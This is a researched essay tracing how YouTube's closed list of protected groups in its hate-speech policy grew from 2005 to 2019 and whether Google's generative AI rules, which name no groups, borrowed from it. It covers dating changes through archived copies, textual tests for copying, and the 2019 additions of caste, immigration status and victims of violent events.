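# From YouTube's hate-speech rules to Google's generative AI policies: what happened to the list of protected groups

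## Which documents are compared, and how their changes are dated

YouTube, which Google owns, prohibits content that promotes violence or hatred against people because of certain attributes. Its *Hate speech policy* lists these attributes in nine entries. Race shares an entry with caste and ethnicity, and sex shares one with gender and sexual orientation. Religion, nationality, age, disability, veteran status and immigration status each have their own. The ninth covers victims of a major violent event and their kin, a much more unusual category than race, religion or age, which are familiar from anti-discrimination law.

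Since March 2023 Google has also had rules for generative AI, meaning software such as its Gemini assistant that produces text or images on request. The main policy, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), forbids people to generate or distribute content that facilitates "Hatred or hate speech", but it names no groups. The earlier version, Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2023), banned content that encourages hatred and had no list of groups either. YouTube's list could still have shaped Google's AI rules, because drafters can borrow from a document without copying its most visible part, and Google describes hate speech in other AI documents too.

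### The documents and whom they bind

YouTube's policy applies to the people who post, and covers their videos, descriptions, comments and live streams, including any external links in them. YouTube removes content that breaks the rule, usually gives a warning the first time, and may terminate a channel that gets three strikes within 90 days. A context exception allows educational, documentary, scientific or artistic material, but the context has to appear in the images or audio of the video itself, so a disclaimer in the title isn't enough. Most of the detailed prohibitions (dehumanising comparisons, slurs, claims of inferiority) refer to "protected group status", so adding or removing one entry in the list changes what all of them cover.

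The Prohibited Use Policy binds users of Google's AI products. People must accept the terms of a service like Gemini before using it (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, *Terms of (Ab)Use*, 2026), and Google's terms incorporate the policy by reference. At first, a separate contract, Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023), required users to comply with the policy. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* require the same of developers who build applications on Google's models (an API is an interface that lets one program call another). On a help page about enforcement, titled *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google says it uses automated systems and human review, sends notices, may restrict accounts after repeated violations, and allows appeals. Hate speech is not among the five kinds of misuse listed on that page, but these are only examples.

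Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* differ in that they concern what the model produces. They address what users do only at the end, where Google refers people to the Prohibited Use Policy. Google "aspires" to have Gemini avoid certain outputs, including statements that dehumanise people or advocate discrimination on the basis of a "legally protected characteristic", and it acknowledges that the model will sometimes break the guidelines. If Gemini gives a hateful answer, the user who receives it has therefore not violated this document, and Google has hardly broken a promise, since it stated only an aim.

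The filter definitions are for developers, who need to know what a category of harm means when they choose how strictly Google's software screens a model's responses for it. Google's *Safety settings* explains that developers make this choice by setting a threshold for a category. In Google's example, the strictest setting blocks anything with even a low probability of being hate speech. *Safety and content filters*, Google's documentation for its cloud customers, gives this full definition of hate speech: "Negative or harmful comments targeting identity and/or protected attributes." The definition only describes what the filter looks for, so it forbids nothing by itself, and it doesn't list the protected attributes.

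Suppose a man asks the Gemini app for a monologue that calls refugees vermin, then uploads a video of himself reading it to YouTube. YouTube's list of protected groups includes "immigration status", which nearly settles whether the video breaks its rules. The Prohibited Use Policy has no such list, so someone at Google (or a classifier) must decide whether the monologue is hatred. Under the app guidelines, Gemini should probably have refused, but whether the monologue falls under their ban on advocating discrimination depends on whether the law protects refugees as such, and Google doesn't specify whose law. The filter definitions would matter only if he had used a developer's application instead of Google's own app.

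### Closed and open lists

A closed list protects only the attributes it names. An open list adds a catch-all, or presents its attributes as examples. The difference can be a matter of a few words:

- Closed: "We forbid hatred based on race, religion or age."
- Open: "We forbid hatred based on race, religion, age or any similar characteristic."

Hatred of veterans falls outside the first rule. Under the second there is at least an argument to be had.

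YouTube's hate-speech policy uses a closed list. It applies to "any of the following attributes" and names nine, with no catch-all at the end. If YouTube wants to protect a new group by name, it has to add that group to the list, so the change can be traced in the text. Google's Prohibited Use Policy has neither a closed nor an open list of groups in its rule on hatred, although it does use an open list for automated decisions in high-risk domains, where "for example" introduces employment, healthcare, finance and several others.

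A ban on hatred that lists no groups could cover more groups than YouTube's nine entries or fewer, depending on how Google applies it. An outsider can't tell which from the text, so the missing list does not show that protection is weaker. It does change what a reader can infer from a group's omission. If a closed list omits caste, hatred based on caste is outside the rule, whatever the drafters intended, but when a rule names no groups, the absence of caste reveals nothing about caste in particular.

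### How a change gets a date

The Prohibited Use Policy has a "Last modified" line at the top, which reads 14 March 2023 in the first version and 17 December 2024 in the current one. YouTube's help page and the Gemini app guidelines have no such line.

A policy's date line is the company's own claim, so it is worth checking against outside sources. For the first version, 9to5Google's *Google publishes its Generative AI ‘prohibited use policy’ and other terms*, from March 2023, describes the policy as "Dated yesterday", so the text was public within about a day of its official date. For the revision, an archived copy of Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2023) from 5 November 2024 still has the old text and the old date. If the date line is accurate, Google made no revision in the twenty months before that copy and introduced the new text in the six weeks between 5 November and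 17 December. Google's announcement, *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, fits this, since it describes the new version as "effective today".

Two copies of the March 2023 text carry the same date but differ slightly. One forbids encouraging users to commit "any type of crimes" and uses the spelling "synthesizing", while the other has "any type of crime" and "synthesising". These are most likely the American and British versions of one policy, not successive edits. A line-by-line comparison therefore has to keep to one variety of English to avoid counting regional differences as revisions.

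Changes to pages without a date line can be dated by comparing archived copies. If one copy has the old wording and the next has the new, the change happened at some point between them, but the exact date is unknown. The best example concerns YouTube's own list. For its article *Advocates cry foul after YouTube quietly removes ‘gender identity’*, The Advocate compared copies in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, a public collection of stored web pages. The phrase "gender identity and expression" was there on 29 January 2025 and gone in the next copy, from 6 February. YouTube therefore made the edit, which it called a copy edit, at some point within those eight days, not necessarily on 6 February. This method can't detect a deletion if the company restores the phrase before the next copy is made.

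Undated edits to this page are not rare. In a copy of YouTube's *Hate speech policy* saved on 12 March 2026, the opening paragraph is about the safety of creators, viewers and partners. By July, a paragraph about impersonation had replaced it, while the list of groups below stayed the same. Nothing on the page indicated that the text had been edited.

The date on which an archive stored a page should not be mistaken for the date on which the page's owner revised it. *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (2014), a technical paper on web archives, gives an example in an appendix. An archive's crawler captured a page in March 2008, when the original server reported that the page had last changed in December 2002. Dating the text by the capture would have put it more than five years too late. The server's date is not always reliable either, because some servers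 give the current time as the time of last modification.

Research datasets have the same limitation. Katzenbach, Kopps and colleagues (2023), in *Platform Governance Archive (PGA) v1*, collected policy versions from YouTube and three other platforms for 2005 to 2021, mostly from the Wayback Machine. They warn that the timestamp in a file's name shows when their system registered the document, which may differ from when the platform published it or put it into force. Their scraper saved at most one new version a week, so a gap of a few days is normal.

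Changes to AI terms can be dated much more precisely. Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks the terms of online services, has run a generative AI collection since 11 November 2025 that checks each document twice a day. The collection's predecessor, *Generative AI Contrib*, did the same from 26 September 2023 to 1 December 2025. If either collection tracked a page without interruption, a change to that page can be dated to within about half a day. Neither collection goes back to March 2023.

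Google publishes old versions of some of these documents. The March 2023 Additional Terms are still on its site, labelled as an archived version, with a link to "all past versions". A later edition, Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) of 9 August, has an "Archived versions" link beside its date and a notice that the terms stopped applying on 22 May 2024 except to some business partners. Google had moved their content into its general Terms of Service, and *Google integrates its Generative AI Services terms into their standard terms* (Biron, 2024) independently records the same date. The record for the Gemini API is better still, with fifteen earlier versions, from 10 May 2023 to 17 October 2025, in Google's *Additional Terms of Service archive*.

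The current Prohibited Use Policy has no such link. When Google announced the December 2024 revision, it linked to the policy "as previously written", but only in a blog post, not in a running archive. Google preserves the successive contracts that require people to follow the policy, but an outsider who wants to know what the policy required on a given day has to rely on the date line and on other people's copies.

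Even a firm date for the one-line definition of hate speech wouldn't show when the adjustable filter behind it changed. Google doesn't update the filter for a model it has already released, but it may update the filter for a future one. The definition could therefore stay the same for years while the filter changed with each new model.

### What would count as descent

Dates can't establish that the AI rules were derived from YouTube's, though they can rule it out if the YouTube wording came later. Establishing it requires some evidence that the people who wrote the AI rules worked from YouTube's, and the possible kinds of evidence differ greatly in strength.

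The best evidence that Google based its AI rules on YouTube's hate-speech policy would be a statement from Google saying so. The closest is a sentence in the Gemini app guidelines, where Google says it draws on expertise and processes developed through work on "various Google products". YouTube may well be one of them, but Google doesn't name it, and could draw on that expertise without reusing the policy's wording.

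The next test is whether the documents share a rare item. Many people listing protected groups would include race, religion and disability without looking at anyone else's list, but very few would include the victims of a major violent event and their kin. If that entry appeared in a Google AI document, copying would be by far the most natural explanation, although both texts could have taken it from a third document. Caste is also useful but less distinctive, because India's constitution has forbidden caste discrimination since 1950. The Prohibited Use Policy has no items to match, so this test can't produce a positive result for it. The negative result doesn't prove that YouTube's list played no part, since the drafters may have consulted it and decided to leave it out.

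Shared word order is weaker evidence of borrowing than a shared rare item, but it can still be convincing when the sequence is long. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), a set of rules for developers of health software, bans using the models to "Perform, promote, or facilitate dangerous, illegal, or malicious activities", then continues with a clause that starts with facilitation or promotion of illegal activities. The general policy of March 2023 has the same sequence, except that the first line lacks the word "promote". Even without a statement from Google, this match shows that one text was based on the other.

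Order calls for more caution when comparing lists of groups, because YouTube's nine entries are alphabetical, and any two alphabetical lists will put their shared entries in the same order. YouTube's older list is more helpful. A copy from 4 May 2024 has thirteen entries in nearly alphabetical order, except that immigration status comes after race, and victims of violent events come before veterans. If an AI document repeated those two irregularities, the match would be hard to explain by chance. The context exception is a weaker match. YouTube and the current Prohibited Use Policy both have "educational, documentary, scientific, or artistic", in that non-alphabetical order, but this concerns the exception and not the groups, and the sequence could be a stock phrase at Google that both sets of drafters picked up separately.

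Shared general vocabulary is weak evidence of copying. A match is evidence only to the extent that it would be less likely without copying. "Hatred", "harassment", "incite" and "protected" appear in both sets of documents, but a lawyer who had never opened YouTube's policy would use these words too, because legislators and other companies use them. For example, the only significant word shared by "protected attributes" in the filter definition and YouTube's "protected group status" is "protected", a standard term of discrimination law.

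## How YouTube's list was built, 2005 to 2018

YouTube's first rule on hatred was in its terms of use. In April 2005, two months after the site's launch, users had to agree not to post anything "hateful or racially, ethnically or otherwise objectionable". The terms named only race and ethnicity, but "otherwise objectionable" could cover almost anything. YouTube later replaced this very open list with a closed one. *Scope Creep* (Mchangama, Fanlo and Alkiviadou, 2023), a Future of Free Speech report on the hate-speech rules of eight platforms, reconstructs the later versions of the rules from archived copies. Its year-by-year table of protected attributes is the best single record of how the list grew, though it needs checking against the surviving copies.

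### From two attributes to ten

In October 2006 YouTube published Community Guidelines, a set of plain-language rules, alongside its terms of use. Counter Extremism Project's *Updated*, a chronology of policy changes at Google and YouTube, gives the month, and the earliest copy that The Future of Free Speech cites is from October 24. The guidelines covered gender, sexual orientation, race, religion and nationality. Ethnicity was still listed only in the terms of use, so it was lost when YouTube removed hate speech from the terms in 2007. This is why the table has six attributes for 2006 and five for 2007. The change looks more like a side effect of tidying the terms than a decision to stop protecting ethnic groups.

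By June 2008 YouTube had a much longer list. It had added age, disability, veteran status and gender identity, restored ethnicity, and removed nationality. A copy from 4 December 2008 shows that YouTube didn't permit "speech which attacks or demeans a group" on any of seven grounds. The Future of Free Speech counts nine attributes, because two of the seven entries ("race or ethnic origin" and "sexual orientation/gender identity") contain two each.

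YouTube may have made this change earlier than "mid-2008". The new text appears in a copy of 11 June 2008, so the change was made by then, possibly some months earlier. The table doesn't settle the date. It counts an attribute for a year if YouTube protected it for at least one month, and it has no mark for nationality in 2008. But a companion table marks slurs and stereotypes as forbidden that year, and YouTube had banned them in the same 2006 provision that named nationality. Those bans were gone by June. If the provision lasted into early 2008, the total for the year should be ten, not nine.

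A copy of the guidelines archived on 21 January 2010 has the same seven entries, but it probably isn't new evidence. The rest of the page seems older than the December 2008 text, since it doesn't mention the "Community Guideline Tips" that YouTube had added in late 2008. The archive most likely saved a page that YouTube had neglected to update. If so, the page has the new list inside otherwise old guidelines, which fits The Future of Free Speech's chronology, in which the list came first and the tips some months later.

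In an undated copy of YouTube's *community guidelines* on an anonymous website, those tips include the advice that criticising a nation is generally fine but "insulting generalizations about people of a particular nationality" are not. The copy is unverified, but it is probably genuine, because it matches the archived guidelines almost word for word and contains the phrases that The Future of Free Speech quotes from the tips. If it is genuine, YouTube's moderators had a closed list without nationality and, further down the same page, an example that treated nationality as protected.

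YouTube restored nationality to the list in 2014, by 5 November at the latest. In March of that year, it had also launched a separate hate-speech policy alongside the guidelines. In the first version, YouTube's definition of hate speech was anything that "promotes violence or hatred against individuals or groups based on certain attributes". YouTube still uses the ten words from "promotes" to "based on", and has only replaced "certain attributes" with a reference to the list below it. Because the sentence names no groups, YouTube can add or remove one without rewriting it, and someone drafting another policy could copy the sentence without the list.

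The Future of Free Speech, which criticises the list's growth on free-speech grounds, counts ten protected attributes for every year from 2014 to 2018. It dates the addition of immigration status, caste and victims of violent events to 2019. But YouTube's *FAQs* on the June 2019 revision treat immigration status as already protected, so YouTube must have added it before that month, perhaps before the end of 2018.

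### What YouTube forbade people to do

A longer list doesn't necessarily mean a stricter rule, because YouTube also changed which speech the rule covered. In 2006 YouTube prohibited slurs and malicious stereotypes intended to attack or demean people. The 2008 revision no longer mentioned slurs and stereotypes, and covered speech that attacked or demeaned a group. The tips of late 2008 added a different test: whether content "promotes hatred against members of a protected group". In 2014 YouTube also removed "demeans" from the guidelines and defined hate speech there as content that "incites hatred".

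Suppose someone posted a video calling veterans stupid and worthless, without urging any action against them. Under YouTube's 2007 rules this wasn't hate speech, because veterans weren't on the list of protected groups. By 2009 it was, because the rules now listed veterans and covered speech that demeaned a listed group. In 2015 veterans were still listed, but a moderator would have had to decide whether the insult promoted or incited hatred, and could reasonably have decided that it didn't.

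The Future of Free Speech describes the same changes as a definition that shrank and then expanded, with slurs and stereotypes explicitly included again in 2019. But its table records only what the rules named. A moderator in 2015 could still have removed a slur as promotion of hatred, so practice may have changed less than the text. YouTube's published figures can't show whether it did, because its counts of removals by reason begin in the last quarter of 2018. That quarter, it removed 18,950 videos for hate speech, 0.2% of all the videos it took down.

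For about six years YouTube also had two definitions of hate speech in force at once. The hate-speech policy covered promoting violence or hatred, while the guidelines, after the late 2014 revision, covered inciting hatred and content that "promotes or condones violence". These overlap heavily but not completely, since someone who applauds an attack on a mosque afterwards has condoned violence but may not have promoted it. YouTube ended the duplication in 2020 by deleting the provision from the guidelines and linking to the policy instead.

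YouTube didn't invent the pairing of violence with hatred. A 2008 European Union framework decision on racism and xenophobia requires member states to punish public incitement to "violence or hatred" against certain groups. This doesn't show that YouTube borrowed from the decision, but it makes the three words alone poor evidence of copying from YouTube. The full ten-word sequence is much better evidence.

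### Veteran status and American employment law

Veteran status is the attribute in the 2008 list that points most clearly to a particular country, the United States. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Comparing Platform Hate Speech Policies* lists the attributes that social media platforms generally protect, and veteran status isn't among them. It is, however, a standard category in American employment law. The Vietnam Era Veterans' Readjustment Assistance Act of 1974 requires federal contractors to take affirmative action to hire and promote certain veterans, and the regulations under it forbid contractors to discriminate against them. The Uniformed Services Employment and Reemployment Rights Act of 1994 covers employers much more widely and forbids them to refuse to hire, keep or promote someone because of past or present military service. Military service isn't among the nine protected characteristics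 in Britain's Equality Act 2010.

The American statutes don't restrict what people may say about veterans in public, and a law that banned speech about them only because it was hateful would conflict with the First Amendment. YouTube could have taken the category of veterans from these statutes, but not the ban on hateful speech.

International human rights law is a much less likely source. The Future of Free Speech measures the platforms against the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Article 20(2) of this treaty requires states to prohibit advocacy of "national, racial or religious hatred" that constitutes incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Articles 2 and 26, which concern discrimination, have a longer list that includes race, colour, sex, language, religion, opinion, property and birth and ends in "other status". A lawyer could argue that "other status"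 covers veterans, but the Covenant doesn't name them. It doesn't name age, disability or sexual orientation either, and YouTube has never adopted language, political opinion or property. More tellingly, YouTube's list had veteran status but not nationality for about six years, although nationality is the closest match to the first ground in Article 20(2). "Ethnic origin" may have covered some of the same cases, but someone working from the Covenant would probably not have included veterans and left out nationality.

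Google's advertising policy is a closer source for the list than any statute. In 2004 a Google spokesperson told the magazine The Nation that the company turned away websites that advocated against protected groups, and gave race, gender and age as examples (*Google’s ‘Haphazard’ Ad Policy*). The full list appears in Perrspectives' *Still Doing Evil*, a blog post of 7 May 2005 by Jon Perr, a marketing consultant whose ads Google had taken down the year before. Google didn't yet own YouTube; it announced the purchase in October 2006.

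| Google's advertising rules, May 2005 | YouTube's guidelines, December 2008 |
|---|---|
| Race or ethnic origin | Race or ethnic origin |
| Color | (absent) |
| National origin | (absent) |
| Religion | Religion |
| Disability | Disability |
| Sex | Gender |
| Age | Age |
| Veteran status | Veteran status |
| Sexual orientation/Gender identity | Sexual orientation/gender identity |

If you delete two entries from the advertising list and change "sex" to "gender", you get YouTube's list. Both lists have the same non-alphabetical order and the same slash in the last entry. Two groups of drafters are very unlikely to have arrived at this independently. Google was still using its list in May 2007, when Perrspectives' *Google Plays Politics with McCain* (2007) quoted it again, and YouTube's own list of October 2006 did not include veteran status. YouTube most likely took its later list, including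 veteran status, from its new parent company in 2007 or the first half of 2008.

The advertising list resembles the equal-opportunity notice at the bottom of an American job advertisement. Race, color, religion, sex and national origin are the five grounds in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on discrimination at work. Other federal statutes covered age, disability and veterans by 2005. No federal statute named the last entry, but California, where Google has its headquarters, already protected workers on grounds of sexual orientation and gender identity. So veteran status probably reached YouTube from employment law through Google's rules for advertisers.

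It isn't clear whether YouTube shortened the list or Google already had a shorter version, and the reason for dropping national origin is unknown. Google's *Program Policies* for Picasa, its former photo service, list the same seven entries as YouTube in the same order, but the page mentions Google+, a social network launched in 2011, so this copy at least is later than YouTube's. The lists continued to match. A February 2016 copy of Google's *User Content and Conduct Policy* for Google+ has the ten attributes that YouTube also protected by then, with nationality inserted just before veteran status. It also uses the phrase "promotes or condones violence", as YouTube had in November 2014.

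### Google's account of its sources

Google has only briefly explained how it chose the protected groups. In an undated leaflet with figures for the last three months of 2020, YouTube says it based its definition of the groups on "existing laws" and consultation with experts in areas such as civil rights and hate speech. Google's *How YouTube evolves and enforces its policies* adds that the experts' fields include violent extremism, supremacism and free speech, and that the experts come from across the political spectrum.

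This statement is consistent with veteran status coming from American employment law, which protects veterans. But YouTube names no statute or country, and doesn't say which attributes came from law and which from experts' recommendations. The statement also covers the whole list as it stood around 2020, including victims of major violent events, a group with no obvious basis in discrimination law. Existing laws therefore can't fully explain every entry, and evidence linking veteran status to American law has to come from other sources.

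The leaflet's explanation is even weaker as evidence about 2008 because YouTube published it at least twelve years after it began protecting veterans, and Google had listed veterans in its advertising rules three years before YouTube did. The explanation may accurately describe what Google's lawyers did when they wrote those rules, or somebody may have supplied it later for a list that nobody remembered drafting. It could also be true indirectly. If Google's advertising staff worked from the law and YouTube copied Google, then the list rests on existing laws even if nobody at YouTube looked at a statute or asked an expert about veterans.

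A few months before the new list appeared, Google was also describing its policies in less legal terms. Whetstone (2007), the company's communications director for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, wrote in *Free expression and controversial content on the web* that "it's not only legal considerations that drive our policies". She added that Google, which had services in more than 100 countries, tried to take local cultures into account. Veteran status fits awkwardly with that aim, because YouTube took a category from American workplaces and applied it to users around the world. The list doesn't specify whether a former guerrilla or a conscript of a defunct army counts as a veteran.

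## 2019: caste, immigration status and victims of violent events

On 5 June 2019 YouTube tightened its rules on hate speech. In a blog post, *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (covered by Benton, 2019), the company promised to remove videos claiming that a group is superior "in order to justify discrimination, segregation or exclusion". Since 2017 it had left supremacist videos up but limited recommendations, comments and sharing, which YouTube said had cut their views by 80% on average. It would now also remove content denying that well-documented violent events happened, such as the Holocaust or the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut.

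The blog post names only seven protected attributes, as examples, and caste is the only new one among them. The details are in an undated FAQ on the revision, which was public by the next day, when PiunikaWeb's *Here's how YouTube's new hate speech changes affect content creators* summarised it. In the FAQ, YouTube lists eleven attributes that it says it already protected, including immigration status and sex, and describes three changes. Two of them barred users from claiming a group's superiority to justify discrimination, even without calling for violence, and from describing a protected attribute as an illness or a deficiency. The third added caste, and victims of major violent events and their kin, to the list.

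A copy of the revised policy survives in Rather Expose Them's *You Can No Longer Criticize Illegal Immigration* (2019), an anonymous and hostile blog post. The post is a weak source on its own, but its list has the same thirteen entries as the archived copy of May 2024, with the same two out of alphabetical order, so the list is very probably accurate. Mchangama and colleagues, in *Scope Creep*, count fourteen attributes because they treat sex and gender as two. The FAQ leaves out gender identity, which YouTube had protected since 2008, probably because its writer meant "gender" to cover both.

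### Immigration status: an uncertain date and no stated reason

Mchangama and colleagues date the protection of immigration status and sex to 2019, which is compatible with the FAQ if YouTube added both before June. Their table does not mark immigration status as protected in 2018, and one month of protection that year would have been enough for a mark. If the table is correct, YouTube added immigration status between December 2018 and 4 June 2019.

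The later limit is much firmer than the earlier one. Mchangama and colleagues cite archived copies of the hate-speech page from March 2014, April 2019 and several later dates, but none from the five years between the first two. YouTube says it made more than 30 policy updates in 2018, and one of them could have changed the list.

Contemporary reports disagree about whether the rule on immigration status was new. The Pennsylvania news site TribLive reported that YouTube had "long prohibited" hatred based on immigration status. Rather Expose Them quotes the American lawyer Robert Barnes, who on 5 June called immigrants "a new protected class", and the Swedish commentator Peter Imanuelsen, who the next day described the rule as new. In the posts quoted, neither man compared the page with an older copy, and they may have been reading it for the first time. TribLive's claim may not be independent,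 since its reporter could have relied on YouTube's own account.

The order of the list slightly supports the FAQ. The FAQ's eleven attributes are alphabetical except for immigration status, which comes straight after race. The revised policy lists caste in alphabetical order, but immigration status is still out of order. This looks more like two edits than one, though a drafter could have put immigration status beside race because the subjects seemed related.

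Early 2019 is the most likely date, though these accounts don't settle it. YouTube was rewriting the page then, and by 7 April it had added a section on educational content. The copy of 7 April might narrow the range, but Mchangama and colleagues cite it only for that section, not for the list.

YouTube gave no reason for adding immigration status. It doesn't mention the attribute in the June announcement, and in the FAQ it only lists it among those already protected. Google repeats the announcement's seven examples in a later account of the revision. YouTube's later leaflet has a general appeal to existing laws and expert advice, but this doesn't explain the addition. YouTube may have regarded the entry as a clarification of nationality or ethnicity. According to Tubefilter (2019), a news site about online video, the company said that many of its updates "are actually clarifications to our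 existing guidelines". But the company's example was dangerous challenges, so applying this to immigration status is a guess.

YouTube's policy forbids promoting violence or hatred against people. It doesn't ban criticism of illegal immigration, although Barnes thought it did. A video arguing for the deportation of everyone without a visa is about government policy, and the FAQ welcomes discussion of controversial topics. A video calling the same people animals breaks the rule, because the policy gives almost exactly that comparison as an example. A video claiming that illegal immigrants are criminals is harder for a moderator to judge, because the speaker may mean only that they broke immigration law, or may be presenting them as thieves and murderers.

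### Caste: eleven years after the Indian launch

Caste is a rank that people inherit at birth, with Dalits at the bottom. It matters most in South Asia, but also among emigrants and their descendants elsewhere. YouTube launched in India in May 2008 and added caste to its list of protected groups in June 2019. *Online caste-hate speech* (Kain, Narayan and colleagues, 2021) reports that Facebook added caste on 31 August 2018 and Twitter on 12 January 2020, and criticises all three companies for taking so long.

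Their date for YouTube, 14 November 2019, is too late, as the FAQ alone shows. It is the date of the first archived copy they found under one version of the policy's web address. Mchangama and colleagues found copies from April and June under an older address for the same page.

The best evidence about who asked for the change is *Caste-hate speech* (Shanmugavelan, 2021), a report for the International Dalit Solidarity Network. Shanmugavelan writes that Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter all added caste in response to anti-caste activists and civil society organisations. This is plausible, but the network campaigns on the issue and has an interest in crediting activists. He names no campaign aimed at YouTube, and his acknowledgements thank staff at Twitter and Facebook but nobody at YouTube. He also lists Google separately from YouTube without naming the Google policy, so another of the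 company's lists may also have included caste by March 2021.

The activists' evidence was mostly about Facebook. Kain and colleagues describe a 2019 report by Equality Labs, an American activist organisation, that documented casteist slurs, messages against anti-caste leaders and hatred of relationships between castes. According to Shanmugavelan, Equality Labs also found that Facebook's moderators almost always left such posts up or restored them. Kain and colleagues also interviewed twelve scholars and activists, ten of them Dalits. Some described abuse that an outsider would miss, because the abusers mixed caste names with words from several languages. The interviews took place in 2021, too late to influence YouTube's decision.

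YouTube said it had consulted dozens of experts before the revision. ADL (2019), an American group that fights antisemitism, was one of the organisations that shared its expertise, but its statement is about white supremacy, conspiracy theories and Holocaust denial, not caste. Tubefilter reports that YouTube considers regional differences when it writes new policies and cites the hate-speech revision as an example. Of the new entries, caste fits this best, and Google also posted the announcement on its India blog as *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019). But YouTube didn't explain why it chose caste or why it did so in 2019.

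Caste fits the new ban on claims of superiority particularly well. In 2002 the United Nations committee on racial discrimination had already called on states to act against the spread of "ideas of caste superiority". Shanmugavelan argues that boasts about "Brahmin intelligence" (Brahmins are the highest-ranked group) imply that everyone else is less capable and so make hate speech seem normal. Such a boast would break YouTube's rule, however, only if the speaker used it to justify discrimination, segregation or exclusion, or demeaned another caste in some other forbidden way.

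YouTube added caste to its policy but not to the form viewers use to report videos. Kain and colleagues found in 2021 that Facebook's form offered caste as a reason, while YouTube's had a general option for hateful content and listed no attributes. YouTube doesn't break down its removals by attribute, so nobody outside the company can tell how many videos it has removed for caste-based hatred.

### Victims: a group that an event creates

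A gunman killed twenty children and six staff members at Sandy Hook on 14 December 2012. According to HONR Network's *Sandy Hook Shooting and the Hoax Campaign Against Victims' Families*, conspiracy theorists then called the shooting a hoax and harassed the families. Lenny Pozner, whose son Noah was the youngest victim, founded the HONR Network in response. In 2018 he co-wrote an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook. He later told the Jewish news agency JTA that Facebook had since taken steps to recognise victims of mass-casualty events as a protected group, which had always been one of his network's core goals.

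Pozner's campaign is therefore the most likely origin of the idea, though his account is about Facebook, and YouTube does not credit any campaigner in its announcement or FAQ. Both he and Koskoff, a lawyer for Sandy Hook families, praised YouTube's decision when it came. Koskoff, quoted in ABC Columbia's *YouTube says it'll ban Nazi accounts and Sandy Hook deniers*, thought the change might be too late to help his clients much but would spare future families "additional pain".

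If Facebook did adopt the category, finding it in a Google AI document would be slightly weaker evidence of copying from YouTube. But Pozner says Facebook doesn't disclose its internal efforts, whereas any drafter could find YouTube's wording on a public help page.

Victims differ from the other groups on the list because they belong to it as a result of a single event that someone else caused. People have a race and an age whatever happens to them, and veterans and immigrants usually have a status that an official record confirms. The entry also covers relatives who weren't at the event, such as parents of children killed at Sandy Hook. YouTube doesn't define "major" or "kin" in the entry, so it is unclear whether a shooting with two deaths would count, or whether a cousin would.

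Hatred of victims also takes a different form. People who attack Dalits do so because they are Dalits, whereas a hoaxer who attacks a Sandy Hook father claims that he is an actor, not a victim. A rule against hatred of victims might miss this, because the hoaxer could reply that he has nothing against real victims. This is probably why YouTube added a second rule to the same FAQ item, banning claims that violent events such as school shootings "were staged" or that the victims are actors.

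The ban on denial and the listing of victims depend on each other. Without the ban, a hoaxer could argue that there were no victims to attack. It is hard to see why a hate-speech policy would cover denial of Sandy Hook if victims weren't on the list, since the hoaxers weren't attacking the families for their race or religion. Holocaust denial is different because it could already count as hatred of Jews under the existing entries for religion and ethnicity. Mchangama and colleagues note that YouTube's ban on calling victims actors doesn't specify that the victims must belong to a protected group. This hardly matters for a major violent event, since the revised list makes its victims a protected group.

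In its leaflet with figures for late 2020, YouTube places denial of violent events under hate speech and harassment of their victims under a separate harassment policy, which covers identifiable individuals. A video claiming that nobody died at Sandy Hook would fall under the hate-speech policy, and a series of videos mocking Pozner by name would fall under the harassment policy. By December 2019, the harassment policy also relied on the list of protected groups. It prohibited malicious insults based on "protected group status" and linked to the hate-speech page, so the 2019 additions to the list strengthened both policies.

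Three months after the announcement, YouTube banned the channel of VDARE, a white nationalist site, then restored it and said the channel hadn't violated the rules. Kaplan (2019), writing for the progressive watchdog Media Matters, objected that one of the channel's hosts had given credence to the claim that the Sandy Hook shooting was fake. YouTube may still have followed its rule, because giving credence to that claim may fall short of denying that the shooting happened.

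### Removals before and after the revision

YouTube removed nearly five times as many videos for hate speech in the last quarter of 2019 as in the same quarter of 2018. The table gives the figures that Mchangama and colleagues took from Google's transparency reports.

| Quarter | Removed for hate speech | All videos removed | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| October–December 2018 | 18,950 | 8,765,783 | 0.2% |
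| October–December 2019 | 88,589 | 5,887,021 | 1.5% |
| April–June 2020 | 80,033 | 11,401,696 | 0.7% |

The share rose even faster than the number in 2019, partly because YouTube removed about a third fewer videos overall. It then fell by half within six months, although Mchangama and colleagues found no noticeable narrowing of the policy. They suggest that YouTube may have had fewer human reviewers early in the pandemic, but say nobody can know without more information from the company. Because removals can evidently change a good deal while the rules stay the same, they describe only a correlation between the 2019 rise and the broader policy.

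Colorlines, a news site about race, reported that YouTube removed more than 100,000 hateful videos between April and June 2019, five times as many as in the previous quarter. That implies about 20,000 removals from January to March, close to the level of late 2018. The sharp increase therefore came in the quarter when YouTube revised its rules, although the new rules were in force for only the last 26 days of that quarter.

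YouTube attributed the spike to the removal of older videos that it had permitted before June. If this is right, the revision caused part of the increase, but much of that part came from a backlog that YouTube could clear only once. The transitional rule in the FAQ fits this explanation, since YouTube removed such videos without giving their owners a strike. The backlog can't explain why removals were still at 80,000 a year later, or at more than 97,000 in the last quarter of 2020.

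None of these figures isolates the effect of the longer list, because in 2019 YouTube also banned claims of superiority and inferiority, hateful conspiracy theories and denial of violent events. A video glorifying the Nazis, for example, would count towards the total whether or not the list had grown. Even a precise estimate of the whole revision's effect would not separate the effects of adding caste, immigration status and victims of violent events.

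### The free-speech objection to a longer list

Mchangama and colleagues object that YouTube's fourteen attributes go far beyond the three grounds in Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. They conclude that the policy raises "serious concerns" under international standards on free expression. They also apply Article 19(3), under which a state may restrict speech only when necessary for a few purposes, such as protecting public order or other people's rights. They think bans on slurs, expressions of contempt and harmful stereotypes are likely to fail this test unless the speaker intends serious harm and the harm is imminent. They consider the bans on conspiracy theories and on denying atrocities clearly excessive.

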